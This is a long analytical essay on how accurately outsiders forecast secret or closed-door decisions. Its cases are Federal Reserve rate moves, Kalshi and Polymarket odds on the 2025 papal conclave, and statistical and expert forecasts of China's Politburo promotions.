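After the Fed began announcing its decisions, the typical surprise fell from about half the size of the rate change to about a quarter. Even the February 1994 rise was less of a shock than the fall in share prices suggests, because futures traders had already priced in 13 of its 25 basis points.

Kuttner's measure seems to separate news from what traders already expected. The yield on one-year government bills rose by about 0.73 points for each percentage point of surprise, but did not respond to the expected part of a change.

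Whether announcements caused the improvement is less clear. Most of the changes before 1994 came between scheduled meetings, so traders had to predict the date as well as the direction. Several also came on the same day as weak employment figures, and Kuttner's measure, which compares prices a day apart, can't fully separate the two effects. After 1994 the committee mostly changed rates at scheduled meetings, but its unscheduled changes still surprised traders. An unscheduled quarter-point cut in October 1998 produced a surprise of 26 basis points, slightly more than the cut itself. Excluding that cut, the average surprise from 1995 onwards falls below 5 basis points, which Poole and Rasche treat as noise.

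The Fed cut rates repeatedly in 2001. Unscheduled half-point cuts in January and April moved the futures contract for the following month by 29 and 42 basis points, while no scheduled cut that year moved it by more than 11.

Kuttner's list also leaves out meetings at which the committee made no change. Poole and Rasche found only nine such meetings between 1988 and 2002 that moved futures by more than 5 basis points, and the largest move was 13 basis points. Four of the nine came before February 1994 and five after. Traders were already good at predicting inaction, so they improved mainly at predicting changes.

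### Kalshi's perfect record

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares the prediction market Kalshi with futures and professional surveys. For each Fed meeting, Kalshi lists a series of contracts on whether the target will be above various levels. Subtracting the prices of neighbouring contracts gives the probability of each outcome. In July 2025, for instance, traders were paying 40 cents for a target above 4.00% after the December meeting and 22 cents for one above 4.25%, which implied an 18% chance of a target range with an upper limit of exactly 4.25%.

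The researchers used these probabilities to calculate a mean, a median and a mode, which is the most likely outcome. On the day before each meeting since 2022, the median and mode both matched the rate the committee then set. They also matched it on the day of the meeting, when futures were off by an average of one basis point, a statistically significant difference.

The comparison is biased towards Kalshi, though, because a median or mode has to be one of the listed outcomes and so has no error if traders favour the right outcome, while futures give an average. If traders think there is a 96% chance of no change and a 4% chance of a quarter-point rise, the futures rate will be one basis point too high when there is no change. Kalshi's own mean is a fairer comparison, and it also had an average error of one basis point. On a measure that penalises large misses more heavily, the mean did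 slightly worse than futures, at 3 basis points against 2.

One meeting accounts for the difference between the methods. In September 2024, traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's traders put more weight on the half-point cut, which the committee chose. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports that this was the only meeting in the study that other forecasters got wrong. Even then, futures prices must have implied roughly even odds of a half-point cut, or better, given how small their errors were over the whole period.

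Angelo dates the record from 2022 to June 2025, which covers 28 scheduled meetings. The committee left rates unchanged at 14 of them, so always predicting "no change" would have been right half the time. Predicting a repeat of the previous meeting's decision would have been right 17 times, or 61%. The market clearly did better than both.

But few of the 28 decisions were still in doubt by the final day. An average futures error of one basis point means that traders gave the wrong outcome a probability of only about 4%. By comparison, traders still gave the losing side 24% on the morning of the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. A perfect record on 28 mostly easy questions is also weak evidence of how often the market will fail in future. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 28 right, and one who is right 95% of the time would have a 24% chance.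 The study found no significant miscalibration in Kalshi's Fed probabilities, either on the day or 28 days ahead, but with so few meetings it could have detected only a large bias.

### How far ahead the accuracy extends

Kalshi loses its advantage further from the meeting. In the study, its average error about 150 days ahead was very similar to that of the professionals in the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations. At around 60 days, it did slightly better than futures. Kalshi's main benefit over the survey at long horizons is that its prices update continuously, whereas the survey comes out about every six weeks.

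Forecasts made many months ahead can be very wrong. In early September 2001, as Poole and Rasche describe, futures traders expected the target to be 3.5% the following June, but it turned out to be 1.75%. Traders could not have foreseen the terrorist attacks of 11 September, but even a week afterwards they expected about 2.5%. In mid-November, after the committee had already cut to 2%, strong retail sales briefly pushed their forecast for June back up to almost 2.5%.

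Months ahead, the committee doesn't know what it will decide either. Its members publish their own rate projections every three months. In June 2026 Kevin Warsh, who had become chair in May, said his colleagues had submitted theirs in pencil. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), he said that members didn't necessarily consider their projected path more likely than not, only more likely than any single alternative. An outsider who had read every private document would still have been very uncertain about rates at the end of the year.

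### Learning the rule, and being told the answer

Outsiders can predict the committee's decisions well at short range partly because they see nearly everything it responds to. Its legal goals are stable prices and maximum employment, it publishes an inflation target of 2%, and the government releases figures on prices and jobs on a fixed schedule. The committee usually chooses between two or three possible rates. Traders can also learn from hundreds of earlier decisions how it responds to economic conditions (its reaction function).

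Prices suggest that traders adjusted as the committee's priorities changed. Diercks and colleagues found that when annual inflation came in 0.1 percentage points above forecasts, Kalshi traders raised their forecast of the Fed's rate by 3 to 4 basis points. Surprises in the jobs figures had no significant effect between 2022 and 2025, when inflation was the committee's main concern. In 2001 and early 2002, when the economy was weak, jobs reports were among the main economic news that moved futures.

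The other reason is that the Fed wants people to know its decisions in advance. It controls an overnight rate, but mortgages and business loans depend on longer-term rates, which reflect what investors expect the Fed to do over several years. Officials can push those rates up before they act by signalling a rise early. Surprises also disrupt markets, as the rate rise of February 1994 did. If prices show a few weeks before a meeting that traders expect the wrong outcome, officials can correct them in a speech, or they may decide it is easier to do what traders expect.

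Both influences shifted the market's forecast before the July 2025 meeting. The implied probability of a cut rose to 25% after two Fed governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, made remarks that traders took as favouring lower rates. A strong jobs report then pushed the probability of no change above 90%, and the committee kept rates where they were.

A final price of 95% is therefore partly a forecast of the committee's decision and partly a result of what its members have said. It's hard to say how much each contributes. The small surprises of the late 1990s, before press conferences and most formal guidance, suggest that traders can predict decisions well just by learning how the committee behaves. But Alan Greenspan, then the chair, testified regularly to Congress and traders studied his words closely, so his statements may also explain why the surprises were small.

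### The newspaper report of June 2022

Occasionally the committee changes course too late to prepare markets in the usual way. In May 2022 Powell indicated that the next two meetings would probably bring half-point rises and said the committee was not actively considering larger ones. On Friday 10 June, new figures showed annual inflation of 8.6%, the highest in about forty years. The committee was due to announce its decision the following Wednesday, and officials don't comment publicly on policy in the days before a meeting.

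On the Monday, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were likely to consider raising interest rates by three quarters of a percentage point. The probability of this implied by futures prices soon went above 90%, and the committee announced the increase on Wednesday. Many traders assumed that officials had guided the newspaper to the story, though the Fed did not confirm this. The article gave everyone the information at once, rather than letting a few people trade on a leak.

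A forecaster who predicted the larger rise on Friday had correctly judged how the committee would react to the inflation figures. A correct prediction made after Monday's article was weak evidence of skill, as it was after the *Dobbs* leak. This meeting is one of the 28 in Kalshi's perfect record.

### What happened when the guidance stopped

Warsh provided a partial test in June 2026, when he dropped forward guidance at his first meeting. He cut the committee's statement from 341 words in April to 132 and removed any hint about its next move. He argued that financial prices are probably central bankers' most important source of information, but that they lose this value when traders merely repeat what the Fed has told them.

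So far, traders have continued to predict the decisions. In July the committee left rates unchanged, as expected, though *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes considerable speculation about a surprise rise. Three of the twelve voters dissented in favour of a rise.

Expectations then changed quickly. Five days before the September meeting, the odds of a rise passed 85%, after what *With Just 5 Days to Next FOMC Meeting* (Duprey, 2026) calls a dramatic reversal within a month. The day before the decision, the odds were 94%, according to *Federal Reserve expected to raise interest rates for the first time* (ABC News, 2026). All twelve committee members voted to raise the target by a quarter point. In October, *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that futures prices implied no change,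 and the committee left its target unchanged.

Three correct forecasts are weak evidence, and the guidance has not entirely stopped. Other officials still give speeches, and in August Warsh said the Fed's main focus should be on prices, which was a strong hint in a month when inflation was 3.4%. The results do suggest that traders can do without explicit guidance when the economic data clearly point in one direction, but a meeting where the data are mixed would be a harder test.

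Traders have had more trouble predicting what the Fed says alongside its decisions. In June the committee voted unanimously to leave rates unchanged, yet the yield on two-year government bonds, which closely follows expectations of Fed policy, rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the day after. The economist Robin Brooks correctly expected the September rise but writes in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (2026) that he did not anticipate how determined the Fed would sound about inflation.

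Forecasters will also get fewer chances to practise. In October Warsh announced that some meetings will discuss strategy instead of setting rates, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Longer gaps between decisions would give the economy more time to change, making the next decision harder to predict from the last one.

### When a warning would defeat the policy

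Central banks sometimes have to surprise markets, as the Swiss National Bank did in January 2015. Since September 2011 it had promised not to let the euro fall below 1.20 Swiss francs, because an expensive franc hurt Swiss exporters. To keep that promise, it had to buy euros at 1.20 from anyone who wanted to sell, so any hint that the floor was ending would have set off a rush to sell. On 12 January 2015 the bank's vice-chairman publicly described the floor as a cornerstone of its policy. Three days later the bank abandoned it without warning, and within minutes the euro was worth less than one franc.

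A hint that the floor might be dropped would have been very expensive for the bank. Suppose traders believed there was a 10% chance that the bank would drop the floor within a week and that the euro would then fall to one franc. A trader who sold a euro to the bank for 1.20 francs could buy back 1.20 euros after the fall, a gain of 20%. If the floor held, the trader would lose almost nothing, because the euro was already trading close to 1.20 francs. The expected gain would be about 2% in a week, enough to attract enormous sums. The bank would have had to buy all those euros at 1.20 francs shortly before they lost value, or else drop the floor immediately.

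When markets misjudge a coming interest rate decision, officials can correct them by hinting at the truth. With the floor, officials had every reason to keep reassuring people until the last moment, so outsiders who relied on official statements were misled. Outsiders could still have reasoned that the floor was unlikely to last forever, especially as the European Central Bank was about to start buying bonds on a large scale, which would tend to weaken the euro. That would have justified giving the floor perhaps a 1% chance of ending in any particular week. This forecast would have looked wrong for more than three years, but under the logarithmic score it would have beaten the 0% implied by the bank's statements.

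## Why did almost nobody predict Pope Leo XIV?

The Federal Reserve usually wants traders to know its decision in advance, but the cardinals who elect a pope want to keep theirs secret. They swear an oath of perpetual secrecy, as Catholic News Service's *Conclave* (2025) describes, and face excommunication if they break it. For most of the process, they also haven't yet made a decision that anyone could leak.

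Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and on 7 May 133 cardinals under 80 shut themselves in the Sistine Chapel to choose his successor. A new pope needed a two-thirds majority, or 89 votes. Nobody declares himself a candidate in a conclave, and no pollster can survey the electors. They vote once on the first evening and then up to four times a day, burning the ballots, until somebody wins the required majority.

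The result of each conclave ballot influences the next. *Forecasting the Outcome of Closed-Door Decisions* (Vaughan Williams and Paton, 2015) summarises an analysis of seven conclaves between 1914 and 1978. The analysis found that a cardinal who had just gained votes tended to gain more on the following ballot, while overnight conversations tended to reduce the leader's vote. A forecaster therefore has to guess both what the electors want when they enter and how they will react to each other's votes.

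The cardinals elected Robert Prevost on the fourth ballot, on the second day of the conclave, though hardly anyone had bet on him. Prevost, who took the name Leo XIV, was an American who had spent much of his career in Peru and then run the Vatican department that oversees bishops.

### The odds in 2025

Pietro Parolin, an Italian who had been Francis's secretary of state, was the favourite throughout, followed by Luis Antonio Tagle of the Philippines, according to Polymarket prices recorded at the time.

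| Date | Parolin | Tagle | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 37% | 26% | not given |
| 1 May | 23% | 19% | Turkson, 17% |
| 6 May | 26% | 20% | Zuppi, 11% |
| 7 May, conclave begins | 30% | 19% | Zuppi, 12% |
| 8 May, white smoke | 62% | 25% | Pizzaballa, 8% |

The first row comes from Axios' *Papal betting markets put their money on the next Pope* (2025). The second comes from a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, which reported that Peter Turkson of Ghana had jumped from 7% in a week for no obvious reason. The next two come from Legit.ng's *Betting Odds Favour Four Cardinals as Leading Contenders for Next Pope* and The Washington Times (2025). CNN reported that Prevost stood at 1% to 2% on both Polymarket and Kalshi before the result.

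White smoke went up at 6:07 p.m. on 8 May, an hour before the cardinals announced the name. During that hour, traders moved sharply towards Parolin. The last row shows the resulting prices, as reported in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *2 bettors win big on massive long shot*. According to a post reproduced by Futurism (2025), Prevost was at 0.3% when the result came out.

The traders reasoned that a quick decision meant a favourite had won. They raised Parolin's chance from about 30% to 62%, which implies that they considered such a quick result almost four times as likely if he had won as if he had not. That was too strong an inference, because in 2013 the cardinals had needed only five ballots to elect a long shot. Many people much closer to the conclave made the same mistake. Vatican officials and almost everyone in the press room assumed that Parolin had won, according to an excerpt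 in the magazine America from a book by the Vatican journalists Gerard O'Connell and Elisabetta Piqué.

### Was the market worse than a lottery?

A forecaster who knew nothing about the cardinals could have given each of the 133 electors an equal chance of 0.75%. To compare the market with that baseline, we need prices for more than the top few names. *In the Network of the Conclave* (Soda, Iorio and Rizzo, 2025) lists Polymarket prices for twelve cardinals, including 1.15% for Prevost. The list has no date but closely matches the prices of 6 May. The twelve prices total about 92%, and we spread the remaining 8% evenly over the other 121 electors to calculate the scores below. Lower is better on both scores, and the Brier scores use the original scale.

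| Forecast | Chance for Prevost | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, about 6 May | 1.15% | 4.47 | 1.11 |
| Equal chance for every elector | 0.75% | 4.89 | 0.99 |
| Polymarket after white smoke | 0.3% | 5.81 | 1.45 |

Before the conclave, the market did better than the lottery on the logarithmic score but worse on the Brier score. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the winner, and the market gave Prevost about one and a half times the equal chance he had in the lottery. The Brier score also penalises probability placed on particular losers. The probability placed on Parolin and Tagle accounts for 0.10 of the market's Brier score of 1.11, and without that penalty the market would have been roughly level with the lottery.

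The equal-chance forecast scores 0.99 on the Brier scale whoever wins. At these prices, the market would have beaten it if the winner had been one of the five cardinals priced above about 7%, whose combined prices implied a 71% chance of winning. If the prices were accurate, traders made a reasonable gamble and lost, but one conclave isn't enough to judge their accuracy. The market did beat the equal-chance forecast on the logarithmic score, but that result is also uncertain because bettors tend to overpay for long shots. If traders believed Prevost's chance was half his price, their actual forecast was worse than the equal-chance forecast on both scores.

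After the white smoke, the market did worse than the lottery on both measures. Traders had become more confident based on public evidence that contained very little information.

Traders had earlier given Prevost and everyone priced below him a combined chance of roughly 9%. If those prices were right, a result at least this surprising should happen about once in eleven conclaves.

### Five centuries of favourites

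The first recorded odds on a papal election are from 1503, when betting on conclaves was already an old practice. The favourite, Francesco Piccolomini, won at odds equivalent to a 23% chance. Sixteenth-century conclaves were bad at keeping their voting secret. During the conclave of 1549–50, the Venetian ambassador reported that merchants knew the state of the voting and that the cardinals' attendants shared in their bets. In the second conclave of 1590, Gabriele Paleotti was at one point the favourite, with a 70% chance. Two influential cardinals then secretly agreed to support Niccolò Sfondrato, and reportedly made fortunes by betting on him at 10 to 1 the day before his election. As Gregory XIV, Sfondrato banned betting on papal elections in 1591 on pain of excommunication, and the ban lasted until 1918.

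Vaughan Williams and Paton's history covers ten conclaves up to 2013 for which we know how the winner stood in the betting. Adding 2025 makes eleven, and the final favourite clearly won three of them, in 1503, 1958 and 2005. That is roughly in line with the betting, since most of the recorded odds on favourites imply chances of about 20% to 35%.

In 2005 the bookmaker Paddy Power first offered odds of 12 to 1 on Joseph Ratzinger, or about 8%, while William Hill favored Francis Arinze of Nigeria. Ratzinger's odds shortened to 3 to 1 (25%) by the last day of the conclave, and he became Benedict XVI. Giving each of the 115 electors an equal chance would have put Ratzinger at 0.87%, so even the opening odds were a far better forecast by the logarithmic score.

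In 2013 Angelo Scola was the favourite throughout, opening at 4.5 to 1 (18%). Jorge Bergoglio, who became Pope Francis, opened at 55 to 1 (1.8%) and finished at 32 to 1 (3%). As in 2025, the market beat the lottery on one score but not the other. Bergoglio's opening odds gave him twice the chance he would have had in a lottery, but the probability placed on Scola was enough by itself to make the market's Brier score worse than the lottery's.

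The 2013 market also looks worse because bettors had good information and barely used it. On the morning of 13 March, after the first ballot, the Vatican reporter Giacomo Galeazzi published in La Stampa the names of five cardinals who were leading the vote, including Bergoglio. Three hours later he reported that the field had narrowed to Scola, Bergoglio and Marc Ouellet. Later accounts supported both reports. Vaughan Williams and Paton had a record of every bet on the exchange Betfair, and found that nobody staked more than £10 on Bergoglio immediately after either article. His price rose after the Guardian's live blog repeated the second report, but the largest bet on him in the next three hours was £69. Betfair did not accept bets from Italy, where people could probably best judge Galeazzi's reliability.

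### The network study

One forecast from 2025 became famous for having found Prevost. Soda and colleagues, at Bocconi University in Milan, mapped the formal connections among cardinals. They linked two cardinals if they served on the same Vatican body, such as a department or commission, or if one had helped consecrate the other as a bishop. The resulting network had 188 cardinals, including some too old to vote, and 2,884 links. They then ranked the electors on three measures:

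- status, which is high for a cardinal with links to others who themselves have high status (a cousin of Google's ranking algorithm, as Scientific American's *The Math That Predicted the New Pope* puts it)
- mediation power, or how often a cardinal lies on the shortest path between two others
- coalition building, an index that combines how tightly knit the cardinal's own group is, how many direct links he has, and how many other groups he reaches

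| Cardinal | Status | Mediation | Coalition building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevost | 1st | 2nd | 8th |
| Tagle | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Parolin | 3rd | 6th | 3rd |
| Erdő | 26th | 12th | 10th |

Prevost ranks very well for a candidate whom bettors gave a 1% chance. But anyone who averaged the three ranks would have picked Tagle, who by later accounts got very few votes.

These rankings also differ from the ones the researchers published before the result. The earlier version appeared on Bocconi's website on 7 May and in the newspaper Corriere della Sera the next morning. It used only senior Vatican posts, both past and current, added some friendships that journalists had reported, and adjusted for age. It gave a top five for each measure. *In the Network of the Conclave*, which Orlando wrote for the university, lists Prevost first for status but not in the top five for either of the other two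 measures. Gérald Lacroix of Quebec was the only cardinal in two of the lists.

If the researchers had forecast only the cardinal who ranked first on status, their success would have been impressive, since a random guess would be right once in 133 tries. But they published 14 different names without probabilities, and 14 names drawn at random would include the winner 10.5% of the time. Journalists did about as well without a network. National Catholic Reporter's *The NCR papal front-runners* included Prevost among its 12 names.

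Before the conclave, Soda said, "We do not claim to predict the outcome of the Conclave," and Orlando acknowledged in an article that Francis would have looked marginal in such a network in 2013. By October, however, *Network analysis identified Prevost as a Conclave frontrunner* (Soda and Rizzo, 2025) described the method as better than bookmakers and AI. One partial success doesn't support that claim, especially since, by the researchers' own account, the method would have missed Francis. Testing the claim would require a rule fixed in advance and several more conclaves, which could take half a century. Researchers could test it sooner by reconstructing the networks as they stood before past conclaves, though they would have to choose the rule before looking at who won.

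People also tried other methods in 2025, and the failures got less attention. In *Complex totopapa*, Antonioni, Re Fiorentin and Valdano (2025) used language models to summarise the electors' public positions on four topics and measure how similar those positions were. They then simulated thousands of conclaves in which cardinals voted for like-minded colleagues and were influenced by how electors with similar views had just voted. Parolin ranked first. Prevost was not among the 19 names available to the simulated cardinals on the first ballot, but adding him afterwards still gave him no substantial chance overall.

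### What seems to have happened inside

Several electors talked about the conclave despite their oath of secrecy. The most detailed account is O'Connell and Piqué's *The Election of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources for its description of the voting. KQ2 relays the book's finding that more than 30 men received votes on the first ballot, but that Péter Erdő of Hungary led and only he, Prevost and Parolin got between 20 and 30. Support then moved quickly to Prevost, who won with 108 votes.

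Religion News Service's *Inside the conclave* (2025), based on interviews with six electors, instead gives Parolin 40 to 50 votes on the first ballot. The accounts conflict on that number, but they agree that Prevost already had substantial support on the first evening and gained from there. The sources all knew the result when they spoke, so their explanations of why he won deserve less trust than their rough vote counts.

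By the night of 7 May, 133 people knew that Prevost was a serious contender, but there is no sign of this in the betting. While his vote was growing, the offshore bookmaker BetOnline lengthened his odds from 16 to 1 on the Tuesday to 25 to 1 on the Wednesday and 40 to 1 on the Thursday, because nobody was backing him. The secrecy that failed in 2013 seems to have held in 2025, at least until the cardinals went home.

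### Four explanations

The election forecaster Nate Silver, in *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?*, blames a feedback loop. Bettors who knew little about the Church copied the media, and the media then cited the odds, so everyone assumed that somebody else knew something. Silver is a consultant for Polymarket, but his explanation is critical of it, and the first ballot supports him. Tagle and Pierbattista Pizzaballa, both much discussed in the press, had a combined 28% chance in the betting. Tagle got less than a handful of votes, according to Religion News Service, and Pizzaballa got one or two, according to the book, as cited by the National Catholic Reporter. Parolin, however, was a serious contender by every account.

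Better information did exist in Rome. Cardinal Joseph Tobin of Newark told journalists beforehand that Prevost had a good chance. One writer recalls being certain it would be Prevost and telling the American network CBS to get ready for an American pope (*A pope of communion*, The Tablet). Another journalist describes having the same hunch over lunch near the Vatican and finding Prevost 12th or 13th on Polymarket (*Ludere in Leone*, The Spectator). We hear about these hunches because they were right, and there were presumably many about other cardinals. It was also hard to tell a good tip from a bad one at the time. An essay in Public Discourse (2025) recounts how a supporter's tip that Prevost "had the votes" was dismissed as one more rumour, because the essayist, like many others, had assumed the cardinals would not choose an American.

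Silver concludes that traders should have hedged more, but that would have helped less than it seems. Averaging the 6 May prices with an equal chance for everyone improves the Brier score from 1.11 to 1.02, which is still worse than the lottery, and lowers Prevost's chance to 0.95%. Traders were mainly wrong about who the contenders were, and spreading the probability more evenly does not correct that.

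A second explanation is that conclaves are rare. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told CNN that he would expect papal markets to be among the least well calibrated, since they get a data point only every decade or two. Traders had 28 Fed meetings to practise on in under four years. The lack of practice must matter, but more of it might not have helped much, because each conclave has a largely new electorate. Most of the electors in 2025 had never taken part in a conclave before.

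Weak incentives seem to explain less. Betfair took about £180,000 in bets on the 2013 conclave. In 2025 bettors put roughly $30 million into Polymarket and over $10 million into Kalshi, yet Leo's price was lower than Francis's had been in 2013. More money did not attract better information, perhaps partly because betting on conclaves is illegal in Italy. CoinDesk's *Bettors Lose Millions Predicting the New Pope as Polymarket Edge Fizzles Out* reports that a trader known as Domer told followers the profitable move was to bet against the overpriced favourites. That strategy would have made money even for someone with no idea who would win.

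The last explanation is that the electors had not made up their minds. Many were strangers to each other, because Francis had appointed cardinals from all over the world and rarely called them together. They asked for name tags after the first day of their preparatory meetings. Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York later said colleagues kept asking him who Prevost was. A vote spread over more than 30 names is what you would expect from such a group.

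Suppose an outsider had known the first-ballot totals in O'Connell and Piqué's account. With three men almost level, a sensible forecast for Prevost might have been 25%, which gives a logarithmic score of 1.39. The market's score was 4.47. On this rough guess, about two thirds of the market's error came from not knowing the electors' initial preferences, and the rest came from the fact that the electors had not yet decided.

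No one person knew all of those initial preferences, however. Prevost's vote total on the first ballot surprised some of the cardinals who had just voted. Before that ballot, a cardinal willing to break his oath could have told an outsider only how he and a few friends meant to vote.

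## How well can outsiders tell who will rule an authoritarian state next?

A conclave meets only when a pope dies or resigns, but the Chinese Communist Party reshuffles its leadership every five years, so outsiders know roughly when to expect a decision and who most of the candidates are. However, nobody knows when an authoritarian leader will die, and hardly anyone outside a plot knows when his colleagues will try to remove him. Outsiders' forecasting records on scheduled promotions, successions and sudden falls differ so much that this section covers them separately.

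### How China fills its top posts

Every five years a congress of the Chinese Communist Party approves a new Central Committee of about 370 full and alternate members. The committee formally elects the Politburo, which has about 25 members, and the Politburo's Standing Committee, which usually has seven and holds the most power. These votes ratify choices that a few leaders have already made in private. In 2007 and 2012, the leadership held secret straw polls on Politburo candidates, which reportedly influenced the result (Thomas 2022, *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). In 2017 the party leader, Xi Jinping, replaced the polls with private interviews, and his associates' share of the Politburo rose from 20% to 60%.

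For two decades outsiders relied on an informal rule called "seven up, eight down". Leaders aged 67 or younger in the year of a congress could stay or rise, while those 68 or older retired. The rule made forecasting much easier because outsiders could tell roughly how many seats would open and who could fill them.

### What a machine learned from past promotions

The political scientists Jonghyuk Lee and Victor Shih tried to replace expert guesswork with a statistical model. They built a database of officials' careers since 1982 and trained several algorithms to identify which characteristics were associated with promotion. The inputs included age, education, the variety of an official's jobs, factional background and past work with top leaders. An ensemble model then combined the algorithms' results into one probability of promotion for each official.

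In *Who's Next?*, Lee and Shih (2017) forecast the outcome of the 2017 congress using ten algorithms, more than 80 features per official and the record of the five congresses from 1992 to 2012. They ranked the 170 members of the Central Committee and then adjusted the ranking by hand. They ruled out people who were over the age limit or whom the party had moved to advisory jobs, and allowed for seats that usually went to a woman, an ethnic minority member or a general.

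Days before the result, Lee published a list of 14 expected newcomers to the Politburo. Three of them were among the 15 who got in. Fourteen names drawn at random from the 170 officials the model ranked would have included about one, so the model had some skill, but not much. It could not have picked some of the newcomers because it did not rank them. Li Qiang and Huang Kunming were only alternate members of the Central Committee, and Cai Qi was not on it at all.

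In *Xi Jinping will Break the Previous Pattern of Political Selection*, Lee presented the list as what the party would do if it followed precedent, and expected it to fail. Lee also named seven front-runners who were close to Xi but whom the model had rated low. Six of them joined the Politburo, a far better result than the model's, though lists of supposed winners were circulating by then and some may have come from insiders.

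### The same method with two different pasts

For the 2022 congress, Lee trained a new version only on promotions under Xi, using more than 250 features per official. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, published the forecast that June. Lee first applied the age rule, which left nine Politburo members eligible for promotion to the Standing Committee. He also reported the method's predictions when trained on the era of Xi's two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao.

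| Candidate | Trained on Xi's era | Trained on the Jiang and Hu era | Promoted in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Xi | 29% | 4% | Yes |
| Li Qiang | 25% | 5% | Yes |
| Chen Min'er | 12% | 3% | No |
| Cai Qi | 11% | 4% | Yes |
| Huang Kunming | 6% | 30% | No |
| Hu Chunhua | 4% | 34% | No |
| Ding Xuexiang | 3% | 7% | Yes |
| Li Hongzhong | 1% | 28% | No |
| Chen Quanguo | 0.5% | 20% | No |

Three of the first model's top four rose, and none of the second model's did.

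Lee reported that the Xi-era model had an AUC, or "area under the curve", of about 72% when he tested it on past promotions. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen official who won promotion than to one who did not, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. It is not the share of forecasts that were right. In 2022, four candidates won and five lost, which makes 20 pairs of a winner and a loser. The Xi-era model ranked 16 of these pairs correctly (80%), and the older model only 4 (20%). With so few candidates, a random ranking would score at least 80% about one time in ten.

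The AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are the right size, and these were far too small. They add up to 92%, which implies less than one promotion among the nine men, but the age rule alone implied two vacancies and four seats actually opened. On the original Brier scale, where lower is better, the nine forecasts average 0.63. Giving each man an equal share of two vacancies would have scored 0.59. Scaling the model's figures up to total two vacancies improves the score to 0.42, so the ranking was useful even though the published percentages were poor forecasts.

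Lee's forecast for the wider Politburo went much worse. In *A Data-driven Assessment of the CPC Leadership*, Lee reported that the model correctly identified promotions at vice-ministerial level 88% of the time in past data. It produced eight names for 2022, and only one, Chen Jining, got in. Its first choice was Hu Heping, a former provincial party chief. Lee doubted that choice because Xi was rumoured to be disappointed in Hu and the party had moved him to the culture ministry. Accuracy across many middle-ranking officials is evidently a poor guide to how well a model can predict a handful of seats that one man fills personally.

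### Experts, rescored on newcomers

Forecasters of the Politburo can score well just by naming people who are already on it. In 2022, anyone who assumed that Xi and all sitting members under 68 would stay would have named 14 people and got 10 right. A stricter test is to count only the newcomers, of whom there were four on the Standing Committee and 13 on the Politburo.

In *How We Fared*, SinoInsider, a consultancy that follows factional politics in the Chinese Communist Party, claims to have correctly forecast five of the seven Standing Committee members, 16 of the 24 Politburo members and 160 of the 205 full members of the Central Committee. It published its forecast a month before the result and says it used no insiders. Three Standing Committee members and 11 Politburo members kept their seats, so SinoInsider must have correctly named at least two of the four newcomers to the Standing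 Committee and five of the 13 to the Politburo. That is a respectable result, but SinoInsider's *20th Party Congress Forecast* (2022) offered five scenarios, and the score is for one of them. Unless SinoInsider picked out that scenario in advance, the score may be the best of five attempts.

Well before the congress, *Selection 2022* by MacroPolo, a think tank that specialised in China, gave a 70% chance to its main scenario, in which Hu Chunhua, Cai Qi and Chen Min'er rose to the Standing Committee. Only Cai did so. MacroPolo gave the other 30% to a scenario in which the premier, Li Keqiang, stayed on, which left no probability for the actual outcome. It had considered a Standing Committee that Xi dominated, but dismissed it as an outlier, partly because Ding Xuexiang seemed too inexperienced to beat Hu. That line-up had five of the seven members right, against four for the main scenario.

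By August 2022, MacroPolo's analysts were doing better at predicting who would join the Politburo. Their *Almost Here* (2022) named six people as likely or plausible newcomers, and four of them joined.

| Forecast | Body | New names offered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, October 2017 | Politburo | 14 | 3 |
| RSIS, June 2022, Xi-era model | Standing Committee | top 4 | 3 |
| Lee, 2022 | Politburo | 8 | 1 |
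| MacroPolo, early main scenario | Standing Committee | 3 | 1 |
| MacroPolo, August 2022 | Politburo | 6 | 4 |
| SinoInsider, September 2022 | Standing Committee | not given | at least 2 |
| SinoInsider, September 2022 | Politburo | not given | at least 5 |

The numbers are too small to rank the forecasters, but they suggest that knowing whom Xi had recently appointed to which jobs was at least as useful for forecasting as having 250 features per official.

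### When the rule stopped working

The age rule failed in both directions in 2022. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both 67, lost their seats on the Standing Committee although they were young enough to stay. Hu Chunhua, who was 59 and whom many had expected to become premier, lost his place on the Politburo. General Zhang Youxia stayed on the Politburo at 72, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, joined it despite being over the age limit. No woman got a seat, although one had gone to a woman at every congress since 1997. Lee had thought it clear, even without the model, who would get that seat.

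Most forecasters had assumed that Xi would make an exception to the retirement rules only for himself. Thomas listed this among his working assumptions in January 2022. It was reasonable, since Xi had let his close ally Wang Qishan retire on schedule in 2017. In August, MacroPolo noted that all 161 personnel changes it had tracked that year had followed the rules, and it called age one of the party's strongest norms. But those changes concerned officials below the top leadership. Xi could enforce a retirement age on thousands of subordinates and still ignore it when he chose the few people he would work with directly.

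*Balances, Norms and Institutions*, an article on Chinese elite politics, argues that analysts had mistaken norms for institutions. A norm is roughly how things have always been done, and leaders can bend it more easily than an institution. The age rule was also only about 20 years old, and the four congresses it had governed were too few to show whether a leader as strong as Xi would feel bound by it.

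A broken norm hurts a forecast more than ordinary bad luck because it causes many errors at once. Forecasters used the retirement-age norm to predict who would leave, how many seats would open and who could fill them, so those who trusted it were likely to be wrong on all three. In *China's fantasy politics*, Ma (2022) reports that more than 1,000 specialists and amateurs entered MacroPolo's contest to predict China's Standing Committee, and nobody named all seven members. Ma, who ran MacroPolo, blames the assumption about retirement age.

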